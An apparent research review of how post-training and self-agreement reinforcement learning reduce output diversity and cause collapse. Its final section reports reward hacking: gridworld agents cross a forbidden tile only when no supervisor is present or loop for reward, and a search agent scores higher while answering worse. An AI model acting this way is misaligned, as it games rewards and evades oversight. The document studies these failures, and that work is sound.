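NoveltyBench tested only models that developers had already tuned, so it can't show what tuning changed. Zhang and colleagues took ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 usefully different answers, GPT-4o gave 2.88, and Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model, gave 6.74. More variety did not always mean a higher combined score for novelty and quality. Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.81 out of 10, below GPT-4o's 3.27, while Gemma 2 2B, another small model, had the highest score at 4.63.

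Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most models. But this compares eight people with one model asked eight times, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one person would probably name the same car as the best every time. When three of the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, their answers varied about as much as the human group's. These models could still give other answers but rarely did without being told to.

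Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared answers from the same model and from different models. They had more than 70 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

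Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

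The evidence also lacks a human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers to three prompts but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Which stage removes the variety

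Karouzos and colleagues could study each training stage separately because the developers of Olmo 3 published its training data and the checkpoints from each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks. The developers trained the Think line on step-by-step reasoning and the Instruct line on a broader mixture of direct answers. The RL-Zero models went through neither supervised fine-tuning nor DPO. The table shows each stage's effect on diversity of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's level.

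| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | (none) | (none) | −7 | 93 |

The Think line learned from solutions by only two other models, which may explain its steep early drop in variety. DPO then had little variety left to remove. In the Instruct line, more variety remained after the first stage, and DPO removed more. This difference could explain why other researchers attribute the loss to different stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), for example, cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

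Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines when diversity falls. Their comparison can't establish this, because Instruct's supervised training started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity. Instruct's smaller loss of 38% is therefore a partial recovery, which either the broader data or the second round of training could have caused.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they hadn't changed much in other ways. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model in repeated sampling, and their stories were preferred to the base model's only about half the time. Reinforcement learning that changed behavior more might have reduced diversity more.

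### Candidate causes

Optimization itself can narrow a model, even with clean data. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* with questions about everyday decisions on which cultures differ, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. They trained models to favor one side and saved checkpoints during training. As intended, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominate the models' ordinary answers, including free-form answers to questions on new topics.

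More importantly, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Longer training increased this decline in all three methods, as did a weaker KL penalty in DPO and RLHF. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the view it was asked to take. Training only on identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged.

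| Comparison | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | The RLHF step after imitation | Raters' tastes and the optimization of reward |
| West and Potts | Tuning as a whole, on one base model | Data, method and prompt format |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Each stage of one model family | Data, method and the order of training |
| Dierking and colleagues | Training length and KL penalty | Little, but the training target is one-sided by design |
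| Skobelev and colleagues | The amount of human data in supervised fine-tuning | No preference training to compare |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity after preference tuning both to algorithms and to preference data, because people tend to prefer familiar text. Skobelev and colleagues summarize evidence for this from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), in which raters favored answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct.

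This matters because a KL penalty preserves the reference model's proportions only among answers with equal rewards. Suppose the reward includes a small bonus for familiarity, α ln π_ref(*y*). For two otherwise equal answers, the best policy's odds are then

π\*(1)/π\*(2) = (π_ref(1)/π_ref(2))^(1 + α/β).

With α = 0.1 and Kirk and colleagues' penalty of β = 0.05, the exponent is 3, so odds of 2 to 1 become 8 to 1. At β = 0.01, they become 2,048 to 1. A perfectly accurate reward model would not prevent this increase, because it would reproduce the raters' taste.

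West and Potts found a related pattern in a small poetry contest among three models. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but raters' overall preferences correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). None of these studies trained two models on the same comparisons with and without the familiarity bias, so it is unknown how much of the narrowing the bias causes.

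Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples, can make its answers too uniform or too diverse. Skobelev and colleagues explain this by separating random errors from systematic ones. Suppose people choose equally between two answers, so their collision probability (the chance that two randomly drawn answers match) is 0.5. If half of all training runs end at 70–30 and the other half at 30–70, the runs are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.58. Random errors therefore make individual models too uniform. A systematic error can have the opposite effect. If people split 90–10 and the model splits evenly, the model is too diverse, because its collision probability is 0.5 and theirs is 0.82.

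They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's. A model that fits its human data closely enough must therefore be about as diverse as that data.

In the main test, four instruction-tuned models answered survey questions as members of particular demographic groups. Three repeated an answer 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people from the same group agreed. The fourth started near the human level, but a little fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.2 on one survey. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four came within 10% of the human level.

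Before fine-tuning, two Qwen models wrote more varied solutions to programming problems than human programmers did, and two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level. Given enough examples, supervised fine-tuning therefore teaches a model the variety of those examples and does not inherently cause collapse. For Olmo's Think line, the examples came from two other models, so it learned the variety of their outputs.

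A chat template is the fixed markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. *The Price of Format* (2025), as cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that templates reduce diversity. West and Potts gave each model its own format, so part of the difference they measured could come from the template. Running the same aligned model with and without its template would show how much. Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format by making the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 32%, but diversity didn't recover, so the visible reasoning wasn't causing the similarity between answers.

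Dierking and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that a weak KL penalty reduces diversity, because they changed the penalty and kept the data and number of steps the same. But a weak penalty can't be sufficient to cause a large loss, since Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty and average diversity changed by only about 5%. The penalty protects only the variety that the reference model still has. If supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed the reference model, a strong penalty helps keep the model being trained narrow too.

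### Narrowing without saturated reward

During preference tuning, a model can concentrate on one kind of answer while its average score is still low and rising, because under a KL penalty only the differences between rewards matter. Many reward models also have no maximum score.

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to saturate, yet it caused the largest loss in the Think line and, in Dierking and colleagues' tests, the same one-sidedness as RLHF. Because each question in their RLHF runs had only two possible answers, they calculated the update exactly instead of sampling rollouts, so uninformative groups played no part in the narrowing.

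Easy reward may still matter on some tasks. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on the grade-school math problems, far more than its average effect. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to a pass-or-fail reward that favored the dominant correct method. But the finished model still got about a fifth of these problems wrong, so the result is better evidence that diversity narrows while reward is rising than that training does damage after reward saturates. Telling the two apart would require tracking the share of uninformative groups alongside diversity, which none of these comparisons did.

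Reinforcement learning can also increase variety if the reward measures it. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that gives an 8-billion-parameter model six numbered roles and rewards each sufficiently good answer for differing from the other five. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Its average score on seven general tests rose by 10.3 points. These results show that reinforcement learning can improve quality without narrowing everything a model can produce. The roles were in use when the model gave the 40 shades, however, so its ordinary answers may not have become more varied.

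### Losing bad answers and losing good ones

Tuning is meant to narrow a model's outputs to some extent. A base model's outputs include false statements, broken code and text that ignores the request, and a model that stops producing them will score lower on most diversity measures. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that when they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss in diversity remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on math, 38% on one set of Python problems and less than 10% on another. On that last set, nearly all the lost variety in meaning had been among wrong programs. However, the Think model's correct solutions were still very similar on a measure of program structure.

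The choice of measure can reverse the comparison. Suppose that in sixteen attempts, a base model gives two different good answers and a tuned model gives sixteen good answers of four kinds. The base model's outputs vary more overall, but the tuned model gives twice as many distinct good answers. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found this kind of advantage for preference-tuned models.

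Varied answers also help when a program takes the most common answer from several attempts. On the grade-school math problems, voting over 16 attempts added 24 points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's. Much of that difference arises because Think already solved 93% of the problems. In a fairer comparison, two Olmo models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, and voting added 15 points for the one with more varied correct answers and 7 points for the other.

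For stories, the trade-off is harder to judge. Both finished Olmo models won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model, as judged by another language model, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A reader who wants one story is better off, but a thousand readers who make the same request would get much more similar stories. On questions about values, even good answers can be too alike if they leave out views that many people hold, and embeddings can't be used to identify which views are missing.

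### Private training data

When developers keep their training data private, outsiders can measure how alike a model's answers are but can't determine the cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different companies' models may resemble each other because they share data sources or were trained on text by other models. Raters with similar tastes would also make models' answers similar, as would clichés already common in human writing. If the developer hasn't released the base model either, researchers can't tell whether the similarity existed before tuning.

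Researchers can trace a model's habits to their source much more specifically when its training data are open. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced recurring stories about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. If a closed model produced the same pattern, researchers could not tell from the pattern alone whether its developer had used those stories, copied another model that had, or rewarded a habit the model learned in pretraining.

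## Experiments that reward a model for agreeing with itself

Preference tuning still depends on outside judgments. Majority voting replaces them with a reward for each attempt that matches the most common answer in its group. Other methods reward confidence, for example by scoring the model higher when its next-token probabilities are far from uniform.

A model rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers can get the maximum reward by answering "0" to every math problem, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. These experiments therefore show what happens to a policy when reward is easy to maximize, although the answers counted as correct also change as the model changes.

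A problem with two possible answers shows how voting differs from training on a known answer. If the model gives the correct answer with probability *p*, an answer key raises that answer's logit at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). With a vote among three attempts, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the rate

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The extra factor is negative when *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.4, rewarding with an answer key raises the probability of the correct answer at a rate of 0.24, while rewarding by vote lowers it at a rate of 0.048. Both rates approach zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1, so the vote moves the policy toward whichever answer is already more likely and then stops changing it.

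### Early gains and later collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of math problems, rewarding it for giving the most common answer among its 32 attempts at each problem. Accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked at about double its starting level for all three collections. On two of them, this worked as well as training with an answer key. On the third, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final level reached with an answer key, and then fell.

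As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. It wrote nearly random tokens, then gave the same final answer to almost every problem. A trainer watching only for falling token entropy could have missed this, because the text before the answer was highly varied. The vote counts only final answers, so the reward did nothing to keep the reasoning intelligible.

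A model can also reason correctly and then give the wrong final answer. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution that correctly reduces a fraction to 109/33, adds the two numbers to get 142, and then gives the final answer as 0. Rahman and colleagues found the same kind of error in science problems.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested majority voting and four confidence rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data. They call collapse inevitable, but in their comparison of models, a small Qwen model that had already trained on reasoning solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80%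 throughout its run. The reward accuracy of a base model of similar size fell to near zero by step 200.

### Voting compared with confidence

How a confidence reward fails depends on its formula. He et al. found that rewarding the probability of a whole answer made answers very short, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Models declined more slowly when the reward was based on majority voting or on self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform.

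*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) also favors self-certainty, after an entropy reward led a model, within a few updates, to produce the same character for every prompt. But in two models described in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on math problems fell to zero.

The early gains from confidence rewards can be brief and superficial. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below their starting level. The improvement came mainly from following instructions better, including the required answer format. Instruction-tuned models, which already followed instructions well, gained little. As training continued, the models less often used words that signal a change of direction, such as "but" and "wait".

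*Co-rewarding* also compares these rewards on tasks outside mathematics. The table shows scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after training on MATH. CRUX tests reasoning about code, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| Reward | MATH-500 | CRUX | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.2 | 25.4 | 57.3 | 31.1 |
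| Answer key | 47.0 | 31.9 | 47.5 | 34.3 |
| Majority vote | 46.8 | 31.3 | 48.0 | 33.2 |
| Self-certainty | 43.4 | 25.9 | 54.9 | 33.3 |
| Low entropy | 43.4 | 24.6 | 54.7 | 33.5 |

Training with majority voting lowered the model's instruction-following score by more than nine points, but so did training with the answer key, so the loss can't be blamed on self-agreement. With confidence rewards, the score fell less, but the model also learned less mathematics. The larger Qwen3-8B lost no points on IFEval under any of these rewards.

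The choice of training problems mattered more for the smaller Qwen3-4B. After training with majority voting on MATH, it solved 90.1% of a set of grade-school math problems, but only 64.1% after the same training on an English version of DAPO. Training with an answer key instead gave scores of 89.8% with MATH and 85.1% with DAPO.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

A trainer can oppose collapse with an exploration term that pushes the policy back toward answers it rarely gives. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong this push must be. Their simplest case is one problem with *n* possible answers. The reward for answer *i* is the chance that another attempt agrees with it, which equals its probability *p*ᵢ. Exploration pulls the policy toward giving every answer equally often. Each logit then changes at the rate

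*p*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − S) + *c*(1/*n* − *p*ᵢ),

where S = Σ *p*ⱼ² is the average reward and *c* is the exploration coefficient. The first term is the plain policy gradient, probability times advantage.

Suppose one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. For the leading answer, the first term becomes M(1 − M)(*n*M − 1)/(*n* − 1), and the second becomes −*c*(*n*M − 1)/*n*. Setting their sum to zero and cancelling the common factor gives the point of balance:

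*c* = (*n*/(*n* − 1)) × M(1 − M).

If *c* is smaller than this, the leading answer gains probability. If it is larger, the leading answer loses probability. With ten possible answers, the formula gives these values:

| Starting share of the leading answer | Coefficient needed to stop it from taking over |
|---|---|
| Just above 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0.27 |
| 50% or more | 0.28 |

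When the coefficient *c* is below 0.10, even the smallest lead grows, so only collapsed policies are stable. Above about 0.28, the pull is stronger at every value of M, and only a policy that spreads its answers evenly is stable. Between these values, the outcome depends on the leading answer's starting share. At *c* = 0.2, for example, the forces balance at shares of about 24% and 76%. A leading answer that starts at 20% falls back to 10%, while one that starts at 30% climbs to 76%. Preventing that climb takes a coefficient of about 0.23.

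Preventing collapse takes less exploration than reversing it because the reward signal gets stronger as the policy recovers. When one answer has 99% of the probability, nearly all attempts agree and the reward hardly changes the policy, so even weak exploration can start to spread out the probability. But as the answers spread out, the attempts disagree more often and the reward again favors the leading answer. At *c* = 0.2, this stops the recovery at 76%. Full reversal requires enough exploration to overcome the reward when M is one half, where M(1 − M) is largest. A policy with no clear leading answer doesn't have to pass through that point.

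These boundaries apply to the agreement reward. A majority vote needs more exploration. With groups of 16 and ten answers, Hwang and Hwang calculate boundaries of 0.36 and 0.77 for the vote, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward measured in groups of the same size. Pulling the policy toward uniform answers is also a poor remedy in practice, because the policy it preserves in this model has no preference for any answer.

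Exploration that treats all answers alike doesn't change how they rank within a single problem, so it can keep a correct second-ranked answer available but can't move it to first.

### Where to add the bonus

A bonus for rare answers can let one answer stay the most common without becoming the only one. Hwang and Hwang give each attempt a bonus equal to a coefficient times −ln(*N*/*G*), where *N* is the number of attempts in the group with the same answer and *G* is the group size. The bonus's effect depends on whether the trainer adds it before or after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

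If seven of the eight attempts in a group give the leading answer and one gives another, the leading answer earns 1 point more from the vote. The rare answer earns ln 8 − ln(8/7) = ln 7, or about 1.95, more from the unscaled bonus. If the trainer adds the bonus to the reward before the division, the rare answer scores higher overall when the bonus's coefficient exceeds 1/1.95, or about 0.51. The division scales everything equally, so it can't change which answer is ahead.

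If the trainer adds the bonus after GRPO divides the vote by its standard deviation, which is 0.33 here, the vote's advantage has already grown from 1 to about 3.02. The bonus is still 1.95, so its coefficient must exceed 1.55. Adding the bonus late raises the required coefficient less when the policy is still spread out, because the standard deviation is larger. For free-form answers, the calculated coefficient is about 1.38.

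The experiment tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong for half of them. The figures below give the share of problems on which the model had collapsed after 200 steps, excluding those it had nearly settled at the start.

| Training with a bonus coefficient of 0.6 | Share of problems collapsed | Runs |
|---|---|---|
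| No bonus, for comparison | 66–79% | 6 |
| Bonus before the division | 0–2% | 6 |
| Bonus after the division | 62–77% | 5 |

Applying the bonus before the division prevented collapse and preserved alternatives, keeping pass@32 at 71.0%, compared with 56.1% without the bonus. But it also lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%, which removed nearly all the improvement over the model's score of 35.4% before training.

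On these deliberately hard problems, a second model that picked the best of 32 answers was right 60.3% of the time when choosing among the untrained model's answers, compared with 56.9% after self-agreement training with the bonus and 52.6% after training without it. Self-agreement training therefore lowered accuracy when the second model could choose among several answers.

### Why more problems can make collapse likelier

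The calculations so far concern one problem at a time, so they explain why a model settles on one answer per problem, but not why it gives the same answer to different problems. That second kind of collapse depends on how many problems the model trains on.

He and colleagues trained models on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. In three repetitions, the 32-problem run never collapsed and the 512-problem run always did. Every run used 32 problems per step, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Part of the difference in stability may therefore come from how often the model saw each problem.

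Shafayat and colleagues suggest that small problem sets are safe because the model soon settles on an answer to each problem. The attempts in every group then agree and give no learning signal, so reward saturation stops training before the model learns to give the same answer to everything. A large set keeps supplying problems on which attempts still disagree, so the pressure to agree continues.

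Ding adds a mechanism based on shared parameters. In this model, each problem has two answers and a logit

*z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*,

where *u*ᵢ belongs to that problem alone, *v* is shared by all problems, and λ is the strength of the sharing. With N problems, each *u*ᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, while *v* collects the signal from every problem. At first, problems that favor different answers largely cancel each other's effect on *v*. A small imbalance can still grow as long as most problems are undecided, which here means that the leading answer has less than about 79% of the probability. More problems slow down the settling of each one and give the imbalance longer to grow.

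The critical number of problems is roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² ln(F\*/F)),

where F is the initial rate at which a single problem's vote pushes its logit, F\* is the highest such rate, and 2.6 is a constant fitted to simulations. If λ is 0.1 and the leading answers start at 62%, this gives about 510 problems. The simulations put the transition at 536. Doubling λ would reduce the estimate to about 130. A model that starts with more than 79% on each leading answer doesn't collapse in this way at any N.

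Ding also trained small Transformers to compare two sums of three digits. A network built so that no parameter could push every answer in the same direction never collapsed. Adding a shared bias made networks collapse again, and nearly every run did when the bias was strong enough. This is good evidence that shared parameters can cause the problem. The theory is much less reliable at predicting what individual networks will do. Its predictions from the starting model were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse.

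A bonus for balancing answers across the batch stopped these networks from giving one answer to everything, but they settled on another pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance.

### An outcome fixed early

In Ding's simulations near the critical size, runs with identical settings ended differently. Random sampling during about the first 100 passes over the problems determined whether a run would collapse. After that, the problems were too settled for the outcome to change.

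Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar early window in language models, during which the correct answer could still win the vote. They followed the vote on each problem while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MATH-500 without labels. Among problems that got worse or stayed wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of votes at the start and almost none by the final third of training. The window lasted for roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on harder competition problems.

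The winning answer changes often during this window, then stops changing before test accuracy visibly drops, which gives trainers a warning that needs no labels. Lin and colleagues used it to weaken updates on unstable votes, give small rewards to common minority answers, and skip some updates after a contested vote had settled. With these changes, the Llama model averaged 29.2% accuracy over four tests, compared with 24.1% under ordinary voting.

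Their other headline result is that, across three models and two tests, 21.6% of problems got worse and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. But these counts don't measure the size of each change. More than half of the Llama model's MATH-500 problems got worse under ordinary voting, yet its average single-attempt accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because the gains on other problems were larger.

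### When voting works

The simplest argument for rewarding self-agreement is that it makes a model give its most common answer more consistently, which helps if that answer is usually right. If the model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, training it toward its most common answer can raise that to nearly 100% without new knowledge. He et al. used an entropy reward to train a model separately on each of 25 problems, and in 22 cases training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. Such training works well when the answers a model is confident in tend to be correct.

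Collecting more votes doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors from those caused by too few attempts. With two possible answers and 101 attempts, the vote selects the correct answer about 98% of the time if the model is right on 60% of attempts, but only about 2% of the time if it is right on 40%.

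A stronger defense of training on majority votes is that when a model trains on many problems at once, the rest of the batch can outweigh a wrong label. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the update from majority votes with the update from correct labels, using the same attempts by five models. On average, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in its output. In one batch, the update from votes was expected to improve performance on 82% of the problems whose majority answer was wrong.

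This works only if the wrong votes push the update in unrelated directions. Randomly reversing up to 30% of correct labels did not change the update's direction. But the update went in the wrong direction when the same share was reversed by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. Widely shared misconceptions could have the same effect, as could any preference that applies to every problem.

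The comparison also leaves out groups whose attempts were all correct or all wrong, because they have no gradient under true labels. In one batch, this removed 92 of 256 groups. Voting can still produce a gradient for those groups when their answers differ, and it can reinforce a popular wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues measured how closely the errors aligned at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps, long before the collapse Shafayat and colleagues saw on DAPO. Their result explains the early gains better than it predicts the outcome of a long run. Training with true labels still gave better final results than voting.

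If training collapses because the labels change with the model, keeping them fixed should help even when some are wrong. Shafayat and colleagues tested this by taking majority votes once, from the starting model, and using them as labels throughout training. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as when the changing model supplied the votes. The fixed labels included the starting model's mistakes, but the model was no longer rewarded for giving every problem the same answer.

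## Experiments in which an easy shortcut earns the reward

When a majority vote determines the reward, the standard of correctness changes as the policy changes. A fixed reward can also fail if something easier than the intended task earns it. Researchers have built such shortcuts into mazes, gridworlds and coding problems, and have measured performance on the intended task separately from the reward.

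### A safe square and a hard goal

Arora and colleagues built SafeMaze, a maze on a 15-by-15 grid. An agent earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal within 50 steps, and nothing if it hits a wall or runs out of time. It can also follow a passage that is always clear to a safe square, for a smaller reward. Every maze has a route to the goal, so a skilled agent would never need the safe square. The policy was a small network with a little prior training on reaching both destinations.

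When the safe square gave a reward of 0.4, GRPO led the policy to choose it every time within a few training steps. So did RLOO, a similar method that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Arora and colleagues then varied the safe square's reward under RLOO. At 0.3 or more, the policy always ended up choosing only the safe square. At 0.2, it still reached the goal sometimes, but it soon stopped improving and mostly chose the safe square. At 0.1, it stopped choosing the safe square and made many errors.

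These thresholds make sense given the agent's initial success rate of about 0.2. At that skill level, trying for the goal earns about 0.2 on average, so a safe reward of 0.3 is better. Training makes the agent choose the safe square more often, so it practices the maze less and its success rate never rises enough to make trying for the goal worthwhile. Once nearly every rollout ends on the safe square, the rewards are equal and the gradient vanishes. Reward has saturated at 0.4, although the agent could eventually have earned 1, and adding an entropy bonus didn't help.

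SafeMaze rewards choosing the safe square by design, so choosing it isn't reward hacking. The maze models how a policy gets stuck on a shortcut, whether or not the shortcut is legitimate.

Arora and colleagues avoid the trap with their logarithmic objective, GracefulRL, which maximizes

J = (1 − *c*) ln S + *c* ln(1 − E),

where *c* is the payment for the safe square, S is the probability of reaching the goal and E is the probability of an error. If the policy stops reaching the goal, ln S falls without limit, so the policy can't settle on the safe square.

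Suppose that attempts at the goal succeed with a fixed probability *q*, which is below *c*, and that the agent makes an attempt with probability *a*. Then S = *aq* and E = *a*(1 − *q*), and J is highest at

*a* = (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.4, the agent should attempt the goal 75% of the time. Its average reward is then 0.25, less than the 0.4 it could earn by always choosing the safe square. Under this objective, the agent gives up some reward now to get practice, which can raise *q*. Once *q* reaches *c*, the best policy is to attempt the goal every time.

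The sampled version still needs some successes to learn from. At a reward of 0.8, runs with 16 or 32 rollouts per update collapsed, while runs with 64 kept reaching the goal some of the time.

The same collapse occurred in language models. Arora and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.4 for answering "I don't know" to a math problem. Under RLOO, it learned to give that answer to every training problem. Under GracefulRL, it solved 21% and declined to answer 58%. In Minesweeper, where stopping safely earned 0.5, a larger model trained with RLOO never won and never hit a mine. With GracefulRL, it won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. When training gave no reward for stopping, it won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%, so an easy alternative can help a model learn the main task if the objective keeps it attempting that task.

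This remedy wouldn't work against a real hack. GracefulRL needs a checker that can distinguish success from the fallback, but a hack works because the checker records it as a success, so the log-probability term would reinforce the hack.

### Gridworlds with a hidden score

The AI Safety Gridworlds, designed in 2017, are small puzzles that test whether an agent does what its designers want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted them to text and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. The models trained on an observed reward, while a hidden reward, which they never received, measured how well they did what the designers wanted.

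Two of the puzzles have a flawed reward. In Absent Supervisor, the short route crosses a forbidden tile, but the observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only while a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but the observed reward is given for entering arrow tiles, so the agent can earn it by stepping back and forth across a single tile. Before training, the models scored near the minimum on both measures. The table gives approximate rewards after training.

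| Puzzle and model size | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B and 14B | 22 | 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure. In their account, the models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and settle on it before finding a safer one. They tried several ways to encourage exploration. A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored regions made it explore more at first, but the model still adopted the shortcut as soon as it found it. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help, and neither did a training method that compares individual actions taken from the same position.

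The models also kept the same shortcuts when trained with a small entropy bonus, and a bonus ten times larger made their text incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao point out that such a bonus makes individual tokens more varied, while finding another route requires the model to follow a different plan for many steps.

Exploration may also have failed to help because there was little extra reward to find. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the detour when nobody is watching, so an agent that tried the detour would learn that it earns less. The 14-billion-parameter model's observed reward was already near the estimated maximum of 40.

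In Boat Race, the loop earned almost as much observed reward as racing. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed nearly perfect laps without any training on the puzzle. It earned 48 in hidden reward but only 24 in observed reward, half the paper's estimated maximum of about 50. So even if a policy had discovered racing through exploration, it would have gained only about two points of observed reward over the loop, a weak training signal.

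Island Navigation fits the exploration account better, because its observed and hidden rewards are the same. Most of the models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and avoided the penalty for further steps. Reaching the goal would have earned far more reward, and one run of the largest model learned to do it. As in SafeMaze, an easy way to end the episode kept most policies from practicing a better one.

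Some of the apparent hacking may have occurred because the prompts listed the agent's possible actions but not its goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 without any training. Repeating the training runs with the goal in the prompt would show how much of the gap was due to leaving it out.

### A search agent that scored well and answered badly

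Verma's search agent was meant to answer questions, so exact match on held-out questions directly measures the intended skill. In one version, the reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The main one, F1, gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. The agent also earned a bonus when its answer overlapped with the retrieved text, and lost reward for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed requests. It could collect the bonus and avoid the penalties even when its answer was wrong.

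At step 500, exact match averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. The agent's answers still looked well supported, with a grounding score of about 88%, and it made only about one query per question. At step 1,302, its outputs grew until they hit the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit wasn't the underlying cause.

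The low number of queries may explain part of the lost accuracy. Some of the questions require two or three searches, and Verma had earlier gained about 15 points on such questions by allowing the agent more turns, whereas a penalty on tool calls discourages extra searches. This explanation is an inference, since Verma didn't test the penalty separately. The reward also hadn't reached its maximum, so it still provided a learning signal, but one that led the agent away from the task.

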